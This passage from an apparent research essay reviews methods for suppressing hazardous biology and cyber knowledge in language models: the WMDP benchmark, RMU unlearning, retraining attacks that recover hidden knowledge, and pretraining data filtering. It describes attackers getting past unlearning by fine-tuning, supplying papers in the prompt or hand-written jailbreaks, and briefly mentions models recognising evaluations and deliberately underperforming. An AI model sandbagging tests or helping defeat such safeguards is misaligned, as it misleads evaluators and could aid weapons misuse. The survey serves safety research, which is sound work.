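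In its summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic described the model as not specifically trained for cyber tasks, but its summary for Opus 5.5 has no such description. Anthropic may have resumed cyber training, or general progress may have closed the gap again. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives Opus 5.5 a capability index of 169.12, about seven points above Opus 5's July score. A similar increase accompanied the earlier jump from 2 exploits to 99. The hub's summaries of the next models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, report how often the models refuse harmful cyber requests but not how well they can hack.

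## Unlearning hazardous knowledge, measured on the WMDP benchmark

Research on unlearning includes before-and-after scores, which are missing for the Claude models. Researchers take a model whose weights anyone can download, try to remove some dangerous knowledge from it, and test both versions. Much of this work uses the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

### One set of questions with two uses

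In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The biology topics include past weapons programmes, research that makes pathogens more transmissible, and the reconstruction of viruses. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon.

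To avoid publishing instructions for attackers, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the hazardous knowledge itself, such as something an attacker would have to learn first or a single component of a weapon. They dropped every question that the experts flagged as sensitive. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend validity claims like the one about low scores.

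AI companies already had tests for dangerous knowledge, but these were private and covered only a few routes to harm. WMDP was meant to let outside researchers measure hazardous knowledge and compare methods of removing it. The same questions therefore became both the measure and the target, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. Li and colleagues guarded against the most direct form of this problem by training only on documents about the same subjects, not on the questions themselves. For biology, however, these documents included the papers they had used to write the questions.

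### How RMU works

Their unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads a text. RMU continues training the model with the aim of making the following quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous texts

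L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of harmless texts

A token is a word or part of a word. M_new(t) and M_old(t) are the activations at one chosen layer in the edited and the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a fixed random direction, and c determines how far the activations must move in that direction. The forgetting term is smallest when every hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activations, which give the later layers no useful information. The retaining term is smallest when harmless texts from Wikipedia produce the same activations as before. The number α sets the balance between the two terms and was 1,200 for the smallest model. Training changes only three layers.

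An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction that was supposed to make the model resemble a novice. Li and colleagues found that a random direction worked just as well, because the benefit came from making the activations large. The objective doesn't refer to particular facts, so a model that still has the facts but garbles its processing of hazardous-looking text would satisfy it as well as a model that has lost them.

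Li and colleagues used RMU to target knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in three open chat models of the time, all far weaker than today's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in dozens of subjects. Random guessing would score about 25% on either benchmark.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
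|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
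| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was an impressive result in 2024 because both targeted scores fell to within ten points of guessing, while the general knowledge score dropped by only one or two points.

### Damage to virology, and none to chemistry

If unlearning one dangerous subject also removes dangerous knowledge that nobody tested, this carry-over makes the model safer than its developer could have known. But the model becomes less useful to customers, with no benefit to anyone, if theknowledge removed is harmless.

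RMU removed much of the models' harmless knowledge in subjects close to its targets. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, but Zephyr and Yi scored no better than chance on them after unlearning. Mixtral kept a little over a third of its advantage over guessing. In computer security, the three models lost between 40% and 64% of that advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much" in these subjects. The models kept most of their knowledge of college biology and college computer science, which are further from the targets.

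The unlearning barely affected scores on WMDP's chemistry questions, the one hazardous subject in the table that RMU did not target. Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. In all four unedited models they tested, including GPT-4, the chemistry score is 17 to 20 points below the biology score. Zephyr's chemistry score did not change after unlearning, but anyone who knew this pattern and saw only its new biology score of 31.2% would expect it to be guessing in chemistry too. The numerical model predicts this error when carry-over is zero.

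Cruder methods reduce more of a model's other abilities. Li and colleagues also tried SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter more for hazardous text than for harmless text. It cut Zephyr's biology score by 13.5 points and its chemistry score by 12.0, but it also cut the overall MMLU score by 17.4. LLMU, another older method, lowered the biology and chemistry scores by about four points each and MMLU by 13.4. RMU is much better by the usual standard, a low WMDP score and a high MMLU score, because it leaves almost all of the model's other abilities intact, including its chemistry knowledge.

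Researchers still use this standard. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents UUE, a method that gets lower biology and cyber scores than RMU on two small models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Comparing methods this way favours those with little carry-over, for the same reason that a company's engineers would favour a change their customers don't notice.

There is some evidence that unlearning also suppresses related knowledge within the same subject, as intended. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from the public benchmark because they were too sensitive, and used them as a private test. Zephyr's accuracy on them was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. A low public score was therefore a fair guide to more dangerous knowledge of the same kind. But the private questions were written through the same process as the public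 ones, so they were about as close to the unlearning target as questions outside the public benchmark can be.

*RippleBench* (2025) measured how quickly the effect fades with distance from the unlearned material. It tested versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on biology questions whose topics were increasingly dissimilar to that material. Accuracy was lowest near the unlearned material and, for nearly all methods, recovered further away. Even on the same topic, accuracy fell much less on questions in a different form than on the WMDP questions themselves.

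That is hard to reconcile with the collapse in MMLU virology scores, since those questions don't come from WMDP either. But the experiments used different models and methods, and probably different strengths of unlearning, so the carry-over measured in one is a poor guide to the carry-over in another. Both results suggest that the effect depends much more on how closely a question resembles the unlearned material than on how dangerous the answer is.

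Better methods may reduce the damage to harmless subjects, but part of the problem is that much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is also ordinary science. A capable model can also combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of removing all high school chemistry to prevent this, which it calls "likely overbroad". *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) also describes dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and useful applications, as a central limitation of unlearning.

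WMDP can also miss changes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined twelve versions of Qwen3-32B, each produced by an attempt at unlearning. Eleven scored the same as the original on WMDP or slightly higher, so the attempts seemed to have done nothing. But TRIAGE detected changes in six of those eleven, mainly outside the material the models were supposed to forget.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

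Li and colleagues offered some evidence that RMU had removed the knowledge and not just hidden it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answers from the edited models' activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. But they noted that RMU changes just three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they trained an edited model further on the hazardous cyber texts, its score on the cyber questions recovered.

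Because the texts contained the knowledge in question, the model may have regained access to knowledge it still had, or it may have learned the material again from scratch. The amount of training it took doesn't show which happened, since nobody knows how much a model that never had the knowledge would have needed.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this problem. They start with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the fact would have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. Formally, let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

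I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Someone with the complete weights and unlimited skill could then only guess.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining can't have taught the model the facts in the test, so if the model now gets them right, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

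They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods. One, gradient difference, trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping other text likely, and the other trains it on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

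recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and all three sources. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods had hidden most of the information and removed little. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. On the dates, much stronger unlearning with RMU made little difference, and retraining brought back the facts even after accuracy on other knowledge had fallen to 25%.

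The figure of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining. A model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which counts as a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%, which still restores most of the original's advantage over guessing (about 79%).

One of Deeb and Roger's experiments suggests that removal is possible. They invented names with random birthdays, taught them to the model in a short extra round of training, and then tried to make the model unlearn them. RMU again only hid the facts, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%. Knowledge from a brief final round of training may be shallow and easier to erase than that from the main training. The dangerous knowledge that worries developers mostly comes from the main training, so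 tests on freshly taught facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

The method can show that information remains but can't prove that it's gone, because a model might hide each fact differently, in which case retraining on some wouldn't reveal the others. It also needs independent facts, which are hard to find in hazardous subjects. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cyber questions, though they say that their filter was deliberately aggressive and most of the questions it excluded were fine. The method doesn't apply to skills such as programming and writing exploits, because they don't divide into unrelated facts, so the experiment has little bearing on what Anthropic did to Opus 4.7.

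### Later attacks and defences

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that recovery can depend on how the model's answers are scored. After further training, unlearned models tended to regain their old WMDP biology scores when the researchers counted the letter (A, B, C or D) the model gave the highest probability. When they counted the most probable answer text instead, scores recovered less, especially for models unlearned with a method called NPO. Further training may therefore restore a model's ability to pick the right option without restoring its ability to state the answer.

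This matters in practice because an attacker needs instructions, not the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. A model that reliably picks the correct date from four options must have information about that date somewhere in its weights, because the wording of a date offers few clues about whether it is correct.

Most other results since then support Deeb and Roger. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every unlearning method tested. Further training was an especially effective attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known methods tested prevented relearning.

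Some researchers try to make unlearning resistant to further training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested this on Zephyr. After unlearning with NPO alone, the model got 26% of WMDP's biology questions right. Further training on 60 samples of the material it was meant to forget raised this to 63%, about what Li and colleagues had measured for the original model. Sixty samples could hardly have taught it that much, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model. With protection against further training added to NPO, the model scored only 36% after the same training.

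This is progress if it holds up, but it shows resistance to only one kind of attack at one scale. Deeb and Roger had tested an earlier method designed to make retraining harder, and they overcame it by searching more extensively for training settings. A model that resists relearning may still contain the knowledge. Developers who want more certainty can filter the material out of the training data, or train a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one.

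### What a low WMDP score can mean

A low WMDP score doesn't show whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge or only stopped using it in its answers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so all the knowledge is still there. The method lowered Zephyr's WMDP cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below the 28.2% that RMU achieved, and MMLU fell by less than a point. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods which do edit the weights usually assume that a question-and-answer test is enough to reveal any knowledge left behind.

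Unlearning can also make a model more likely to say it doesn't know. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU version 62.5% and the NPO version 94.2%. A model should choose this option if it has forgotten the material, but it would also do so if it had only learned to avoid the subject.

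Some of the questions can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without the questions themselves. All three models picked the right option for 405 of them, or 32%. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The remaining 868 questions form a harder version of the test, WMDP-Bio Robust.

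A model with no knowledge of dangerous biology that could use the same clues would get those 405 questions right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for a total of about 49%. RMU lowered its three models' scores to between 31% and 34%. The comparison is rough, because small models like Zephyr may be worse at spotting such clues. But it suggests that RMU impaired the models' reasoning about anything resembling virology, instead of only removing their knowledge of it. That would also explain their results on introductory virology.

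*BenchMarker* (2026) gives a reason not to dismiss all 405 questions. A model may pick the option that differs from the others, which takes no knowledge of the subject, or it may infer the question from the options and then answer it, which does take knowledge. If some correct answers come from the second method, a model with no knowledge of the subject would score somewhat less than 49%.

The cyber questions have similar flaws. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after an attack on an unlearned model. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. Some of the apparent recovery in knowledge may therefore be a recovered ability to guess well, though 28 questions are too few to say how much.

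These flaws can make a model look knowledgeable when it is only guessing well, or ignorant when it still has the knowledge but avoids or garbles the subject. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, try to improve the benchmark with an extended version called WMDP++. It adds active attempts to extract the unlearned information, which test for hidden knowledge, and harmless questions close to the forbidden subjects, which test for unwanted damage. Neither addition measures the effect on other dangerous subjects.

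### When hiding the knowledge is enough

Li and colleagues have a good reply to much of this criticism. They proposed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through the company's servers. Such a company can apply unlearning just before it deploys the model, and again after customers train their own versions. Customers then cannot retrain the unlearned model, so they cannot recover knowledge that only retraining can bring back. Vetted virologists and security professionals could use the original model, which would also make up for some of the damage that unlearning does to harmless subjects. Deeb and Roger agree that safety does not strictly require complete removal.

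The reply holds only if the weights stay private and the company controls the last round of training. It also requires that no prompt can bring the knowledge back, which is much harder to establish. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology question and one cyber question. The search jailbroke the original Yi model within 50 steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. That result is encouraging, but two questions is a very small sample, and Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people got past RMU with prompts they wrote by hand. A company that relies on the knowledge staying hidden needs skilled people to keep trying to extract it.

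Even if nobody succeeds, the low score applies only to people who use the model through the company's servers. Anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model and recover most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. That is a reason to base security for the weights on the model's score from before unlearning, as OpenAI's 2023 framework would have required.

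## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

Unlearning is applied to a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, and most of the evidence suggests that much of that knowledge stays in the weights. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a chosen subject before pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text from hundreds of millions of documents.

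A filter removes documents based on their subject, regardless of how the model answers any test. A model that was never trained on documents about a subject should do badly on every question about it, including those that evaluators didn't think to ask. Filtering therefore suppresses capabilities more broadly than adjusting a finished model until its score falls. How broadly depends on what the filter removes and what the model can infer from the remaining documents.

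### From a word list to a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 410 million web documents, plus a smaller collection for the last part of training, to remove the kind of knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. Running a language model on every document would have taken a lot of compute, so they began with a word list.

They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. They then dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 entries, including names of viruses, proteins and laboratory techniques. They approved every document in which a simple text search found fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total.

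The other 8% could go to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text is to be hazardous. It processed long documents in pieces and removed the whole document if any piece looked suspicious. Even with both steps, filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used in training.

Any filter will miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. On test documents, more than a third of which were hazardous, the word list alone had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44% to 58%. Its precision must be far lower on the open web, where few documents are hazardous. The word list flagged 8.42% of web documents. The classifier then removed only the flagged documents it rated more likely hazardous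 than not, which made up 0.94% of all web documents. If the classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine documents flagged by the word list was hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In their main experiments with the classifier, they removed any document it judged more than about 1% likely to contain hazardous knowledge.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) show why missed documents matter. They filtered out medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and deliberately made some of the filter's labels wrong. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove more text, because it then caught nearly all the medical text but left some text on other subjects, which a large enough model could still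 learn. However, the most aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens. An article on farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. A token filter can replace just the medical words with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' biology ability less than document filtering did.

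### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from the last part. Their weak filter was the same as the strong one in the main part but added the classifier in the last part, where it removed 4.96%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25% on the WMDP questions.

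| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, questions with shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP biology, questions without shortcuts | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, alternatives hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

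General ability hardly changed, and the average rose slightly with the weak filter. The amount of hazardous knowledge the filters prevented varies by row.

O'Brien and colleagues built the stricter question sets because WMDP is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They classed 405 questions as having shortcuts because three other models had answered them correctly from the options alone. In the strictest version, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as its choice. They left out 197 questions that don't make sense in this form, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

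On the full benchmark, the filtered models kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. On the strictest version, which hides the alternatives, the strongly filtered model kept none of it and the weakly filtered one kept about a sixth. The full benchmark therefore made the filters look only half effective. But the strictest version can't show a large loss, because even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing on it. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model of similar size, scored 72.4% on the full benchmark and 46.3% on the strictest version.

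The filtered models also lost 17 to 24 points on the questions with shortcuts, although their general abilities were intact. Many of those questions must therefore require some knowledge of the subject, as *BenchMarker* suggested. The filtered models' scores also suggest that a model without this knowledge gets about 40% on WMDP, which is below the rough estimate of 49% but above the scores of Li and colleagues' unlearned models.

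The filter might also have lowered scores by removing so many exam-like texts that the models were unused to multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 such questions about other subjects. Both models gained about two points on the WMDP questions that had no shortcuts, and the gap between them stayed the same.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

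Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the hazardous knowledge left out of their pretraining. They trained the models on WMDP's hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For comparison, they gave the same training to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Attackers had typically overcome earlier protections of this kind within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking.

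Retraining on the hazardous papers can't by itself show whether knowledge was missing or hidden. A better test was to train both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches almost no hazardous biology. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their ability to answer the hazardous questions, so they must have had the knowledge all along. The filtered models' scores did not change.

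Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents than O'Brien and colleagues did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as one treated with RMU to match an unfiltered model on medical text. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much as the RMU model. The two studies may differ partly because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced the risk of removing harmless text against the risk of keeping hazardous text.

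In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already has suitable texts could undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter for less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good texts may be the real obstacle, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. This is plausible where the dangerous material is scattered or secret, but less reassuring where an attacker can download the relevant papers.

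### Hazardous information supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 difficult questions, each based on the abstract of a hazardous biology paper, and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, since they could still read and use facts they had never learned.

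Circuit breaking was better here because it also disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

A closed-book test is therefore weak evidence of what a filtered model can do when it can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search tool could find the information without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing for single facts, but less so for a capable model that can read dozens of papers and combine them into a plan, which few people could do alone. Evaluators have to give a filtered model search tools and relevant documents during the test to find out how dangerous it is in use.

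A company that keeps its weights private could also take advantage of this by selling everyone the same filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive research only for vetted customers.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic has tested filtering on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples as the classifier and used it to scan a whole pretraining collection. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal amounts of text, one with the filter and one without.

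They reported that filtering reduced the models' accuracy on WMDP questions by 33% "relative compared to random baseline performance". Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 percentage points. But guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model had an advantage of 8.7 points and the filtered one had 5.8:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filter removed a third of the model's score above what guessing would give, which is the right way to measure lost knowledge. A reader who mistakes the 33% for a drop in the whole score would expect the filtered model to score about 22.6%, which is worse than guessing. The figure is also imprecise because the unfiltered model scored only a little better than guessing. If the reported margins of 0.4 points on each score are standard errors, the 33% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

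On the same scale, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 46% of the advantage on the full set of biology questions. An effect was probably easier to detect in those models, since the unfiltered one scored nearly 28 points above guessing.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code at their chosen filtering setting. When they filtered more aggressively, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most.

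### How far the effect spreads

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data lowers a model's ability broadly within that subject. Rathi and Radford did not aim their medical filter at any of their tests, yet medical ability fell on every measure they used. Their largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. In free-text answers to ordinary health questions, models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Ability in biology fell slightly, and ability in other sciences did not fall.

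Filtering training data can have quite a narrow effect. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences instead of text, and left out the proteins of some or all viruses. When they removed only certain viral families, performance fell mostly on those families and hardly at all on other viruses. A filter that removes only the pathogens in a test may therefore do little to reduce a model's abilities with other pathogens.

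Carry-over to a different dangerous skill is probably near zero. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor Chen and colleagues report before-and-after scores for hacking, but in Anthropic's experiment the filter had no significant effect on how well the model predicted code. Zero carry-over would correspond to γ = 0 in the numerical model.

Even within biology, a model may need general ability more than knowledge. Filtering out every virology paper would probably barely change a model's result on the RNA task that Anthropic used on Opus 5, because the prompt supplies all the data.

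Models can also regain part of a filtered skill from material that the filter allows. Maiwald and colleagues took a model that had seen no viral proteins and trained it further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements. The filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one when both received the further training, but its usefulness to an attacker depends on its own ability.

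Cyber skills are harder to separate by subject. A developer can remove guides to writing exploits, but source code, bug reports and security patches teach much of the same skill, and customers need a model that understands them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as its example. It also lists as open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Opus 5's rapid progress at exploits without deliberate cyber training suggests that they can.

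### Whether filtering works on larger models

Filtering has so far worked better on larger models, even though they learn more from each document and so might be expected to learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power they had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size.

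*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the filtered model, the less it learned of the excluded subject compared with an unfiltered one, and the harder it was to retrain. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with size in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, which had up to 3 billion parameters. As size increased, the unfiltered models improved quickly on viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only about 36% as much. The two improved almost equally on non-viral proteins.

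Larger protein models cost more to retrain, but none cost more than about $80. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

All these models are far smaller than the ones companies sell. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of documents the filter missed or from a few examples in the prompt. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model that has to work out dangerous material step by step would reveal more of what it is doing to the classifiers that monitor it.

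### Filtering documents about AI

Some researchers want to filter out text about AI itself. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford also suggest removing material on how researchers test and monitor models. A model trained on less text about evaluations would be less able to recognise one and deliberately do badly on it, so this kind of filter could make other test scores more reliable.

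*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a broad filter that used a word list to remove discussion of AI from the training data. The resulting model showed less misaligned behaviour than one trained on the unfiltered data. Adding artificial documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced misaligned behaviour much more than filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge and tendencies. A model needs precise facts to explain how to modify a virus, and those facts come from a small share of documents, but it can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without any specific knowledge. They tested a small model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful retraining than an unfiltered model, and a few examples of bad behaviour in the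 prompt made it misbehave more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Tuning the filter to the test

A developer can adjust a filter until the model scores low enough on a test of hazardous knowledge to pass. Both main experiments used WMDP to build the filter and to measure its effect. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold from curves that plotted WMDP scores against harmless abilities. O'Brien and colleagues took their word list from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. This is reasonable in research on whether filtering can work at all. But a company could go further and remove only the sources of a known test, and its model would then score low on that test while learning the rest of the subject.

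Tuning a filter is more expensive than tuning a finished model because every attempt requires a new pretraining run. One run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A developer could save money by tuning the filter on small models first, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the filter's effect on larger models would be fairly predictable.

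The best answer to the objection is that others can inspect the filtering rule without relying on the model's score. They can read the word list, run the classifier and check how many documents it removes. They can also run it on hazardous documents unrelated to the test. Suppose a filter removes 98% of the papers behind the test questions but only 40% of comparable papers on other pathogens. The inspectors would then know, without testing the model, that it is less ignorant than its low score suggests. Inspecting an unlearning method reveals less, because a list of the texts a developer used doesn't show whether the method removed the knowledge from the weights.

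Inspectors could also ask how the developer chose the filter's settings. Rathi and Radford set their main threshold by how accurately the classifier labelled a sample of text, rather than by the models' medical scores. A company that did the same before training would have little chance to tune its filter to a capability threshold.

However, inspecting a filter can't replace testing the model trained on the filtered data. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on sample documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it to recheck what the smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the sample documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real ones.

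Developers also have a good reason to keep some details of their filtering private, since a list of removed documents would show attackers what to read. EleutherAI's post on *Deep Ignorance* explains that the team could be fairly open because the knowledge they filtered was only a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The team still withheld the removed documents. A company that filters real weapons material could show its filtering rule to a government institute instead of publishing it.

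Companies have so far disclosed little about their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still found this information missing from many model reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a language model's training text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

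## Confining a capability to removable parameters, and retraining a copy after removal

A data filter always misses some hazardous documents, and unlearning mostly hides what a finished model knows. Researchers have tried two ways around these problems. In one, the model trains on hazardous text but stores what it learns from that text in a reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes. In the other, the developer unlearns a finished model and trains a new copy on its outputs, hoping the copy will pick up the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Most experiments used small models and replaced the dangerous subject with a harmless one, such as Spanish or multiplication.

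### Sending updates to a reserved part of the network

After each batch of text, the training program works out how each parameter affected the prediction error, starting at the output and going back through the layers, and then adjusts the parameters. The quantity that determines each adjustment is called a gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied gradients by a mask that depends on the text:

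gradient used = m × ordinary gradient

For hazardous text, the mask m is 1 in the reserved part of the network and usually 0 in the corresponding ordinary part. The mask determines which parameters training updates, but does not affect the model's predictions.

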